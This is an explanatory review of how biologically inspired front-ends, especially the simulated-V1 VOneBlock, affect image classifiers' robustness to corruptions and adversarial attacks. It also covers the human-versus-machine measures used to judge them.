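# Biologically inspired front-ends, foveation and peripheral vision in neural network models

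## How do people and image classifiers see differently, and how is the difference measured?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of simple computing units. A training algorithm adjusts the units' settings until the network correctly labels a large collection of example pictures. These networks match or beat people on ordinary photographs, but many fail on pictures that people find easy, such as a photograph with some grain added, and they often depend on features that people pay little attention to.

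One line of research tries to reduce these failures by copying parts of the primate visual system. In one common design, a fixed first stage (the front-end) transforms the image roughly as the eye or early visual cortex would, and an ordinary trained network (the back-end) assigns the label. Other designs keep fine detail only around one point of the image, as the eye does (foveation), or feed the network several such glimpses in turn. Judging these designs requires some knowledge of early vision and of the tests researchers use to compare people and machines.

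### From the eye to the visual cortex

Vision starts in the retina, where photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals. Cones, the photoreceptors for daylight and colour, are most densely packed in the fovea, a small region at the centre of gaze. Rosenholtz, Yu and Keshvari (2019), in *Challenges to pooling models of crowding*, put its diameter at about 1.7 degrees of visual angle, a little less than the width of a thumb at arm's length. The periphery is the other 99% of the visual field. Vision scientists describe positions there by eccentricity, the distance in degrees from the point of gaze.

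Photoreceptors pass their signals through intermediate cells to the retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to light in only one patch of the image, its receptive field. Typically, light in the centre of the field excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the reverse. The cell therefore responds little to an evenly lit patch but strongly to a spot or an edge. *Learning parallel and hierarchical mechanisms for edge detection* sets out the usual mathematical description of the field, a narrow bell curve minus a wider one.

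About 80% of the retina's roughly one million ganglion cells are midget cells, which have small receptive fields and carry fine detail. In *Asymmetries around the visual field*, Kupers, Benson and colleagues (2022) report that between 1 and 20 degrees of eccentricity, cone density falls 10-fold and midget cell density falls 80-fold. Near the centre of gaze, a single cone feeds a pair of midget cells, one for increases in light and one for decreases. Farther out, many cones share one midget cell, so the periphery loses much of its detail in the connections between cones and ganglion cells.

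The optic nerve leads to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station in the thalamus. Two of its cell types recur in the models: parvocellular (P) cells, which compare colours such as red and green, and magnocellular (M) cells, which have no colour tuning. From the thalamus the signal reaches the primary visual cortex (V1), where many cells respond best to an edge or a set of stripes at one orientation. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel divided these cells into two types some 60 years ago, as *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* recounts. Both types respond best to one orientation, but a simple cell responds only when the light and dark stripes fall in particular places within its receptive field, while a complex cell responds wherever in the field they fall. Modellers usually represent a simple cell with a Gabor filter, a striped pattern that fades out under a bell-shaped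 envelope.

V1 maps the visual field very unevenly. The cortical magnification factor is the area of cortex that serves one square degree of the field. *Basal Dendrites of Layer-III Pyramidal Neurons* gives an estimate of 16 square millimetres at 2 degrees of eccentricity in people, and the area drops steeply farther out. Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026), in *FOVI*, calculated that if the whole visual field had as much cortex per square degree as the centre, V1's long axis would be 1.2 metres, about 25 times its real length. A V1 of normal size with peak resolution throughout would cover a field only 3 degrees wide.

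Researchers disagree about how much of this unevenness comes from the retina. Kupers and colleagues found that, out to 20 degrees, V1 devotes more of its surface to the fovea than the density of midget ganglion cells would predict. *Unpacking the V1 map* reports a nearly constant 18 ganglion cells per millimetre of cortex between 2 and 9 degrees, and speculatively attributes most of the decline with eccentricity to the retina. The two analyses cover different ranges, but in both the retina explains a good part of the decline. Resolution also varies with direction. At 3.5 degrees, Kupers and colleagues found about 52% more V1 surface for places to the left and right of gaze than for places above and below it. In Blauch and colleagues' model, resolution depends only on eccentricity.

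Crowding, the difficulty of identifying an object when others are close to it, limits peripheral vision more than low resolution does. A reader who stares at a cross can usually name a single letter A off to one side, but when other letters surround the A, it becomes hard to identify or seems to turn into a mixture of letter parts. The A becomes legible again when its neighbours are moved beyond a critical spacing of about 0.4 to 0.5 times the eccentricity, so a letter 10 degrees from the point of gaze needs 4 to 5 degrees of clear space around it. Blur cannot explain crowding, since a lone A at the same place is legible. Many researchers think the periphery keeps only summary statistics, which are averages and correlations of filter responses over regions that grow with eccentricity. This pooling preserves texture but loses exact position. Rosenholtz and colleagues developed one of these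 pooling models and defend it. Rival accounts start from the observation that people often report a neighbouring letter in place of the target, as if they had lost only the letters' locations.

People compensate for poor peripheral vision by moving their eyes. According to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, they make about three fast jumps, or saccades, a second. Between saccades, the eye rests on a point for some 200 to 300 milliseconds. People take in nearly all useful information during these fixations, because the brain largely suppresses visual processing during saccades. Peripheral vision helps to select the next target. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural computations in the foveal and peripheral visual fields during active search*, drew on recordings from several brain areas and concluded that foveal and peripheral attention jointly shape where the eyes go. The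 journal's editors would have liked the paper to separate attention more clearly from eye-movement planning.

### What a network receives

A standard classifier takes a small square image, typically 224 by 224 pixels, with the same resolution everywhere. A convolutional network slides a set of small filters, for example 3 by 3 pixels each, across the image, then repeats the operation on the results in each later layer. The receptive fields of its units grow with depth, but within a layer they are the same size at every position. A vision transformer cuts the image into equal patches and relates every patch to every other. Both kinds of network usually produce their answer in one pass, and neither has a point of gaze from which eccentricity could be measured.

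Image classifiers use small inputs partly to limit computation. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of pixels and patches. A transformer relates every patch to every other, so that part of the computation grows 16-fold. Efficiency is therefore a reason to use foveation apart from any effect on robustness, and it is the main reason Blauch and colleagues give.

### Three ways in which classifiers fail

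The clearest difference is that distorting an image reduces networks' accuracy more than people's. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested people and three well-known networks on the same pictures under twelve manipulations, and collected 82,880 human responses in the laboratory. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were more robust to every other manipulation, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation. Under strong random noise, one of the networks, ResNet-152, classified almost every picture as a bottle.

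Training a network on one kind of distortion did not always help it with another. A network trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise, in which scattered pixels turn black or white, performed at chance on images with uniform noise, a grain that looks much the same to people. A network trained on uniform noise classified such images better than people did. A good score on a distortion may therefore reflect little more than practice with that distortion.

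Adversarial perturbations are changes computed to make a network err. The standard example, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda that a network relabels "gibbon" after a change no one can see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy presented it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). For each pixel value, they calculated whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

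Their explanation is that tiny changes add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose a unit multiplies each value by a weight and sums the results. If each value changes by 0.007, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by about 1,054 times the average size of a weight, although no single change is visible. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

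The third failure is reliance on texture or background. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, replaced the texture of a cat in a photograph with elephant skin. People still saw a cat, but ResNet-50, another widely used network, changed its label from "tabby cat" (71.1% confidence) to "Indian elephant" (63.9%).

Texture here is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training pictures but does not define the object. Water would be a shortcut for "boat" if nearly every boat in the training set were afloat. Training gives a network no reason to avoid such cues. The same study reports that a network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an animal's outline, had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of test images, against 92.9% for an unrestricted network. The evidence cited here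 on backgrounds is weaker. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) say that recent networks very likely use background pixels on hard images, but they did not test this.

### The measures

Nearly all the tests build on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them narrow, including over a hundred breeds of dog. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. For "top-1" accuracy, only the network's first answer counts, while for "top-5" the right label can be any of its first five. Some studies use smaller sets such as CIFAR-10, with ten categories and very small pictures. For comparisons with people, researchers usually merge ImageNet categories into 16 everyday ones such as dog, chair and car.

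*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test for common corruptions. It consists of ImageNet test pictures damaged in 15 ways at 5 levels of severity, which gives 75 versions. The corruptions are three types of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness) and four digital effects (changed contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression). Many papers report mean accuracy over the 75 versions, but Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, the mCE divides the network's errors, summed over the five severities, by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. It then averages the 15 results. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

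A network may have a low mCE only because it is accurate on all images, including clean ones. The relative mCE therefore measures only how much corruption raises the network's error above its error on clean images. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but Hendrycks and Dietterich saw no improvement in the relative mCE. They also discourage training on the test corruptions, for the reason the salt-and-pepper experiment illustrates.

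Training on pictures collected across the web in effect breaks that rule, because the web is full of blurred and compressed images. Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test networks trained this way. It uses six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web, including mosaics of other pictures and bent vertical strips. They also tested 19 people in the laboratory to provide a human baseline. ImageNet-C remains a fair test for networks trained only on clean ImageNet pictures, including many of the biologically inspired ones.

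Other test sets change the style of the picture but keep the object. ImageNet-R contains renditions such as sculptures, while ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing contain sketches, cartoons and drawings. In Stylized-ImageNet, an algorithm repaints each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicts the label.

Accuracy under attack is the share of images that a network still labels correctly after an adversarial perturbation. The number means little without the maximum size allowed for the perturbation and the norm used to measure that size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 4/255 lets each value move by up to 4 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. Limits on the L2 or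 L1 norm allow large changes to a few pixel values if the others barely change.

Measured robustness also depends on the attack. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) use projected gradient descent (PGD), a common choice. PGD takes many small steps, 64 in this paper, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, and pulls the image back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. They test four sizes of limit for each norm, from 1/1020 to 16/255 for L∞. Accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, since a better attack may find errors that this one missed.

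The cue-conflict test, a systematic version of the cat with elephant skin, measures shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another in 1,280 images, using only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. People and networks then chose among 16 categories, and the instructions to the human participants favoured neither cue. Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. A network that gives the shape category for 200 images, the texture category for 600 and something else for 480 has a shape bias of 200/800, or 25%. ResNet-50 scored 22% and people scored 96%. The measure ignores the 480 other answers, so a network can have a high shape bias and still recognise few of the images. Because the shapes came from photographs of objects on a white background, the test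 cannot detect reliance on backgrounds.

Error consistency is the measure closest to the question whether a machine sees as people do. It asks if two observers fail on the same images. Two accurate observers will agree on many images by luck alone, and Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

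Agreement here means that both observers are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are independent, chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If two observers each label 80 of 100 images correctly, chance alone would make both right on 64% of the images (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), for an expected agreement of 68%. If they actually agree on 76 images, with both right on 68 and both wrong on 8, they share twice as many errors as expected by chance, and kappa is κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A kappa of 1 would mean identical sets of errors, 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a negative value means that each observer tends to succeed where the other fails.

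Kappa ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, so if one observer calls a cat "dog" and another calls it "truck", they count as agreeing. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) describes kappa as free of the contribution of accuracy. This holds for a kappa of zero, but the maximum kappa still depends on the gap between the two accuracies. If one observer is right on 95% of images and the other on 60%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.15, even when the second observer also errs on every image the first gets wrong.

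People do not reach 1 with one another either, so the human-to-human value serves as the ceiling, which depends on the viewing conditions. In *HumanVQA* (2026), where people answered questions about pictures, one participant's agreement with the rest was 0.51 and 0.63 in the two main conditions and below 0.4 when the picture appeared only briefly. Sampling error also makes it hard to rank networks. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated the published values for 52 networks and found margins of error so wide that no network could be reliably distinguished from its neighbours in the ranking.

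A few papers also report results from Brain-Score, a platform that rates how well a network's internal activity predicts recordings from neurons in the visual cortex and includes some behavioural tests. A high score does not guarantee that a network makes human-like errors.

Much of the human data in these comparisons comes from one short look. In the distortion experiments, the picture was shown for 200 milliseconds before a noise pattern replaced it, which limits feedback within the brain and leaves hardly any time for an eye movement. These conditions are a fair match for a network that works in one pass, but the human scores leave out whatever people gain by looking around.

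### Why one score can rise while another falls

Corruption tests measure a network's average performance on images damaged without regard to that network, while attacks measure close to its worst-case performance, using damage computed specifically for it. Random changes largely cancel out and computed ones add up, so resistance to corruption implies little about resistance to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Networks trained with random noise as large as the attack still misread 86% to 90% of attacked digits. Training on attacked digits, known as adversarial training, reduced the error to 17.9%. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) also cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack.

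Increasing a network's shape bias can lower its accuracy, because texture helps identify objects in ordinary photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet alone, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81% and it became more robust to most distortions. But its top-1 accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 76% to 60%, and it became more sensitive to blur. Training on Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet together recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

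Higher accuracy can even make a network's errors less like a person's. Suppose the two earlier observers with a kappa of 0.25 are a person and a network, and an improved version of the network correctly classifies the 8 images that both had got wrong, with its other answers unchanged. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. The two now agree on 68 images, all of them classified correctly, but chance alone would give 72.8% agreement, so kappa drops to about −0.18.

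## What does a simulated primary visual cortex do at the front of a network?

VOneNets are image classifiers with a fixed model of V1 as their front-end. Dapello, Marques and colleagues described them in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). They built VOneNets after finding that existing networks whose internal activity better predicted the responses of V1 cells in macaque monkeys also withstood adversarial attacks better.

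### The correlation behind the design

The neural data were recordings from 102 V1 cells in monkeys that viewed 450 small images of textures and visual noise. For each of 30 networks, Dapello and colleagues chose the layer that best matched V1 and fitted a linear regression from that layer's activity to each cell's responses. They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in a cell's responses that the regression predicted on images left out of the fit. To measure robustness, they used PGD attacks under all three norms. The perturbations were tiny, with an L∞ limit of 1/1020, a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

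Across the 30 networks, accuracy under attack and explained V1 variance had a correlation of 0.85. The three adversarially trained networks explained more V1 variance than any of the others, but the correlation was still 0.73 without them. Differences in clean accuracy did not explain the correlation either, because dividing each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy raised it to 0.94. Accuracy on common corruptions had no such general link with explained V1 variance.

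Later work that started from robustness also supports the link. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that more robust networks predict V1 better, and *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* found that adversarial training improved predictions for both V1 and V4, a later visual area. A correlation leaves open whether resemblance to V1 makes a network robust or robustness makes it resemble V1. Dapello and colleagues tested the first possibility by designing a network to resemble V1.

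### Inside the VOneBlock

The front-end, called the VOneBlock, follows a classical description of V1 cells by applying a linear filter, then a nonlinear step, then noise. It replaces the first block of an ordinary network, which in ResNet50 is one layer of filters with its normalisation, rectification and pooling.

The linear stage has 512 Gabor filters, each 25 by 25 pixels. The model treats the 224-pixel image as 8 degrees wide, or 28 pixels per degree. Each filter reads one of the three colour channels and produces a response at every fourth pixel, which gives a grid of 56 by 56 responses. A response is the sum of the pixel values under the filter, each multiplied by a weight from this formula:

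G(x, y) = 1/(2πσₓσᵧ) · exp[−½(x′²/σₓ² + y′²/σᵧ²)] · cos(2πf·x′ + φ)

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

The cosine makes the stripes. Its frequency f is the number of light-dark cycles per degree, and its phase φ sets where the light stripes fall. The exponential is the bell-shaped envelope. Its widths are σₓ = nₓ/f and σᵧ = nᵧ/f, so nₓ and nᵧ give these widths in stripe cycles. The angle θ rotates the whole pattern, so x′ measures distance across the stripes and y′ measures distance along them.

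Dapello and colleagues drew these numbers at random instead of training them. They used distributions that physiologists had measured in monkey V1 for preferred orientation, preferred frequency, and nₓ and nᵧ jointly, and a uniform distribution for phase. The frequencies run from 0.5 to 5.6 cycles per degree, so one cycle spans 5 to 56 pixels. Ordinary networks also learn some Gabor-like filters in their first layer, but ResNet50's are only 7 pixels wide and vary much less in size. The VOneBlock applies V1 measurements from the central part of the visual field at every position, so it models foveal V1 and has no periphery.

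In the nonlinear stage, half of the 512 channels act as simple cells and half as complex cells. If L(φ) is the linear response of a filter with phase φ, then

simple response = max(0, L(φ))

complex response = √[L(φ)² + L(φ + 90°)²] / √2

A simple cell passes on positive responses and replaces negative ones with zero. A complex cell combines two filters that are identical except that their stripes lie a quarter of a cycle apart.

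A small example, with stripes that repeat every four pixels and no envelope, shows the difference. Along a row of four pixels, the weights of the first filter are 1, 0, −1, 0 and those of its partner are 0, −1, 0, 1. The image contains the same stripes, with brightness measured from mid-grey. When the image lines up with the first filter, that filter gives 1×1 + 0×0 + (−1)×(−1) + 0×0 = 2 and its partner gives 0. The simple response is 2, and the complex response is √(4 + 0)/√2 = 1.41. The table repeats the calculation as the image's stripes move to the right.

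| Shift | Pixel values | First filter | Partner | Simple cell | Complex cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Half a pixel | 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| One pixel | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Two pixels | −1, 0, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

A shift of one pixel reduces the simple cell's response to zero but leaves the complex cell's response unchanged. As the stripes move, the two filter outputs follow a cosine and a sine, whose squares add up to a constant. The complex cell's response therefore does not show whether a light or a dark stripe lies at the centre. With the envelope restored, the response is only roughly constant, and it falls once the pattern leaves the receptive field.

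The last stage adds noise. A real V1 cell's spike count varies between presentations of the same image, with a variance about equal to its mean, as in a Poisson distribution. The VOneBlock first rescales its responses so that their average is 0.324 spikes, the average for real cells over 25 milliseconds. It then adds Gaussian noise to each response, with a variance equal to that response, and scales the result back. At the average response, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57, which is larger than the response itself. The VOneBlock doesn't use true Poisson noise because whole-number spike counts would block the gradient calculations that an attack needs, making the network look more robust than it was. The noise stays on during both training and testing.

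A transition layer connects the VOneBlock to the back-end. At each of the 56 by 56 positions, it turns the 512 noisy responses into 64 weighted sums, because ResNet50's next layer takes 64 channels. The transition layer and the back-end are then trained on ImageNet in the usual way.

The finished VOneBlock explained 37.5% of the variance in the V1 data. That was more than any ordinarily trained network in the comparison and in the middle of the range for the adversarially trained ones. The figure was 29.6% with Gabor settings from another group's V1 model.

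### Accuracy on clean, corrupted and attacked images

Dapello and colleagues compared VOneResNet50, which has a ResNet50 back-end, with the plain ResNet50 and two specially trained ResNet50s. One was adversarially trained with L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. The other, the strongest network on common corruptions at the time, was trained on Stylized-ImageNet and on noise optimised to confuse it. The attack score is the average accuracy under six PGD attacks, a weaker and a stronger one for each of three norms. All figures are top-1 accuracy in per cent.

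| Network | Clean | Corruptions | Attacks | Mean of corruptions and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 | 42.3 |
| Stylized images and optimised noise | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 | 34.9 |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 | 45.6 |

The paper's headline gains of 18% over ResNet50 and 3% over adversarial training are percentage-point differences in the last column. The gain over ResNet50 comes almost entirely from the attacks, where VOneResNet50 was 34.7 points better. On corruptions it was 1.2 points better. VOneResNet50 did slightly worse than the adversarially trained network under attack, and scored higher in the last column only because adversarial training had lowered accuracy on corruptions below that of the plain ResNet50. The network trained for corruptions did 12.6 points better on them than VOneResNet50.

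VOneResNet50 did have practical advantages over adversarial training, which takes a lot of compute and lowered clean accuracy by 13 points. The VOneBlock needs no special training and lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points. It also improved robustness to attack in two other networks, AlexNet and CORnet-S.

The attacks were weak, however. VOneResNet50 had an accuracy of 61.9% with an L∞ limit of 1/1020 and 30.3% with a limit of 1/255, where ResNet50's accuracy was close to zero. At 4/255, the limit used in the adversarial training, VOneResNet50 also fell nearly to chance. It could tolerate perturbations about four times as large as ResNet50 could.

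The small average gain on corruptions combines large gains on some with large losses on others. The last column below shows how VOneResNet50's accuracy changed when the authors retrained it without noise.

| Corruption | ResNet50 | VOneResNet50 | Difference | Effect of removing the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.6 | 34.6 | +5.0 | +2.2 |
| Shot noise | 27.9 | 33.4 | +5.5 | +2.2 |
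| Impulse noise | 24.5 | 31.9 | +7.4 | +2.1 |
| Defocus blur | 38.8 | 37.8 | −1.0 | +3.3 |
| Glass blur | 26.1 | 35.7 | +9.6 | −5.5 |
| Motion blur | 37.9 | 37.4 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Zoom blur | 34.5 | 34.0 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Snow | 30.1 | 25.2 | −4.9 | +2.5 |
| Frost | 36.7 | 36.8 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Fog | 43.6 | 30.1 | −13.5 | +12.0 |
| Brightness | 66.8 | 62.4 | −4.4 | +2.6 |
| Contrast | 38.8 | 28.5 | −10.3 | +10.0 |
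| Elastic warping | 44.8 | 48.7 | +3.9 | −2.8 |
| Pixelation | 47.0 | 63.3 | +16.3 | −4.0 |
| JPEG compression | 55.1 | 61.0 | +5.9 | −4.0 |

VOneResNet50 did better than ResNet50 on damage to fine detail, such as pixelation, glass blur and the three kinds of noise. It did much worse on fog and reduced contrast, which people handle well. Removing the noise in the VOneBlock brought accuracy on these two almost back to ResNet50's level. The noise probably does more harm here because low contrast weakens the filter responses, while the standard deviation of the noise shrinks only with the square root of the response. Weaker responses are therefore noisier relative to their size.

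### Which components matter

To find out where the gains came from, Dapello and colleagues removed or changed one component of the VOneBlock at a time and retrained the network. Every altered version still had higher mean accuracy over corruptions and attacks than ResNet50.

Without complex cells, accuracy under attack fell by 4.5 points, while accuracy on corruptions barely changed. Without simple cells, accuracy on corruptions fell by 4.8 points. Removing all filters above 2 cycles per degree raised accuracy by about 7 points on each kind of noise and by 3.7 to 11.5 points on the blurs, but lowered it by 9.5 points on fog and by 4.7 points on clean images.

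Drawing the Gabor parameters from uniform distributions over the same ranges, instead of the distributions measured in monkeys, reduced accuracy on corrupted images by only 1.1 points and did not reduce accuracy under attack. The detailed statistics of V1 therefore seemed to contribute little, which complicates the biological interpretation.

Noise contributed most to robustness against attacks. Without it, accuracy under attack dropped by 30.6 points to about 20.5%, only 4 points above ResNet50, while accuracy on clean and corrupted images rose slightly. The V1 filters also mattered, because adding the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50 produced less than half of VOneResNet50's total improvement.

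The noise could help by disrupting the attack or by changing what the back-end learns in training. Dapello and colleagues separated these effects by switching off the noise in a trained VOneResNet50 before attacking it. More than half of the gain in robustness remained, so most of the benefit came from the noise's effect on training.

This result complicates the correlation that inspired the design. VOneNets with and without noise explain V1 responses about equally well, yet one is far more robust than the other. A close match to V1, measured this way, therefore does not guarantee robustness. The paper describes the relationship between V1 similarity and robustness as "far from resolved".

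### Checks on the attacks

Randomness can make a network look robust when it is not. PGD uses the gradient to choose the direction of each step, but in a noisy network each gradient estimate is partly random, so an attack that doesn't account for this may fail. Dapello and colleagues wrote the noise in a form that lets gradients pass through it, and averaged ten estimates at every step. At an L∞ limit of 1/255, averaging lowered VOneResNet50's measured accuracy under attack from 36.4% to 30.3%.

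Dapello and colleagues added controls when they revised the preprint in October 2020. On 500 images, they tried many step sizes and up to 128 gradient estimates per step. The most effective combination reduced accuracy from 29.2% to 26.0%, compared with 0.8% for ResNet50. Running the attack for 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by only another half a point, and restarting it from several random points did not make it stronger. With the noise switched off, an attack that searches along the boundary between two labels gave almost the same results as PGD. Accuracy also fell to zero as the perturbations grew, as it should if the attack works. These controls make it unlikely that the gain against small perturbations is an artefact, but they do not show a gain against larger ones.

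### Combining several V1 variants

Different versions of the VOneBlock helped with different corruptions, so combining them might help with all. Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, using Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories and images of 64 by 64 pixels. They trained eight networks with a smaller back-end, ResNet18: the standard VOneResNet18, two with reduced or no noise, three with only low, middle or high frequencies, one with only simple cells and one with only complex cells.

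All eight networks were less accurate than a plain ResNet18 on clean images, and none clearly beat it on all four groups of corruptions. The eight were then combined into an ensemble, which averaged their output scores for each image before choosing a label. Two other ensembles served as controls, one of eight plain ResNet18s and one of eight standard VOneResNet18s. The networks within each control differed only in their random starting values. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged within each group of corruptions.

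| Network | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 58.9 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 25.5 | 27.2 |
| Standard VOneResNet18 | 52.3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
| Low frequencies only | 39.0 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 19.0 | 26.6 |
| Middle frequencies only | 49.3 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 25.7 | 32.0 |
| High frequencies only | 54.6 | 26.2 | 16.6 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Eight ResNet18s | 62.9 | 23.9 | 19.6 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
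| Eight standard VOneResNet18s | 56.8 | 33.5 | 22.2 | 27.4 | 30.0 |
| Eight V1 variants | 59.3 | 34.6 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 |

Baidya and colleagues report a 38% improvement over ResNet18 on corrupted images, which is the average of the relative gains in the four corruption groups. Mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions rose from 23.2% to 31.0%. Part of the rise comes from using eight networks, since eight standard VOneResNet18s together reached 27.9%. Varying the V1 models added about 3 points.

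The middle-frequency network deserves more attention than it received. Alone, it averaged 30.0% on corruptions, only a point below the ensemble, and it beat the ensemble on blur. It improves on ResNet18 by about 35%, calculated using the paper's method. The ensemble mainly adds 10 points of accuracy on clean images, and it requires eight times the computation.

Distillation reduces the computation needed by training a single "student" network to reproduce the ensemble's output scores. A plain ResNet18 and a standard VOneResNet18 hardly benefited. A VOneResNet18 without noise improved on ResNet18 by 13% on corrupted images and nearly matched it on clean ones. The noise apparently prevented the standard VOneResNet18 from learning much from the ensemble. The paper describes both ensembling and distillation as "hardly biologically-plausible".

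### How later work has revised the results

Piper and colleagues got results similar to the original measurements in 2025, when they retrained VOneResNet50 with slightly different settings as a baseline for their own front-end. Its accuracy again rose slightly on corruptions (40.4% against 38.8%) and fell on weather. Under L∞ attack, its accuracy was 62.6% at 1/1020 but 1.2% at 4/255.

The VOneBlock's near-tie with adversarial training in 2020 depended on small perturbations. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) put the VOneBlock in front of a small network and tested it on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, which is the usual limit for that dataset and eight times the largest L∞ limit that counted towards the 2020 attack score. Under PGD, its accuracy was 9.5%, about what guessing among ten categories would give, while an adversarially trained network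 reached 31.5%. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so the result does not transfer directly to ImageNet, but it agrees with the collapse at 4/255 there.

Su and Kempe also replaced the VOneBlock with a scattering transform, a fixed set of mathematical filters at several scales that uses no data from monkeys. With Gaussian noise of constant size, this front-end had 24.8% accuracy under the same attack, but only 46.1% on clean images, compared with 58.7% for the VOneBlock. With less noise, its accuracy was 56.3% on clean images and 20.7% under attack. Fixed filters plus noise can therefore produce this kind of robustness without the measured properties of V1.

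There is better evidence that the measured properties matter for robustness to corruptions. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) repeated the ablation in which uniform distributions had made so little difference, this time on Tiny ImageNet and with the noise removed from both versions. The network with V1's own distributions did better on all 15 corruptions, and uniform sampling lowered accuracy by a relative 8.7%.

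Their analysis suggests that the difference came from which filters were available, since the back-end gave similar weights to similar filters in both networks. Uniform sampling produced many filters with very fine stripes and very small receptive fields, a combination that is rare in V1. These filters responded strongly and dominated the signal that reached the back-end. Barbulescu and colleagues reject the explanation that V1's distributions merely blur the image, because both networks had similar numbers of high-frequency filters and the V1 version was slightly better on clean images.

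The word "necessary" in their title is too strong, because the experiment compared V1's distributions with only one alternative. Baidya and colleagues' middle-frequency network also departs from V1's distributions, yet it was far more robust to corruptions than the standard model. Adding more biological detail has not reliably helped. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) tested several further V1 mechanisms on corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures. Only tuned normalisation, in which the activity of other cells scales down each cell's response, raised overall accuracy, from 27.8% to 28.3%.

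Researchers have also questioned how V1-like a bank of Gabor filters is. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) used a different measure, based on whether images that a model represents similarly also evoke similar activity in V1. On this measure, a Gabor filter bank was only weakly related to V1, with correlations below 0.03. The early layers of a ResNet-50 were about ten times more Gabor-like than those of an untrained network but matched V1 less well. The study covered only three families of models, too few to rule out a weak relationship, and did not test the VOneBlock.

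Later layers can also undo what the front-end achieves. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) treated a network's response to each frame of a video as a point in the space of possible activity patterns, and measured how sharply the path through these points bends. In a VOneNet, the V1 stage straightened the path, but the trained layers after it made the path more curved again. *Monkey upload* argues that V1 is too early a stage to copy alone, because its cells react to very small changes in the image, and instead trains networks to match several areas of the macaque visual system.

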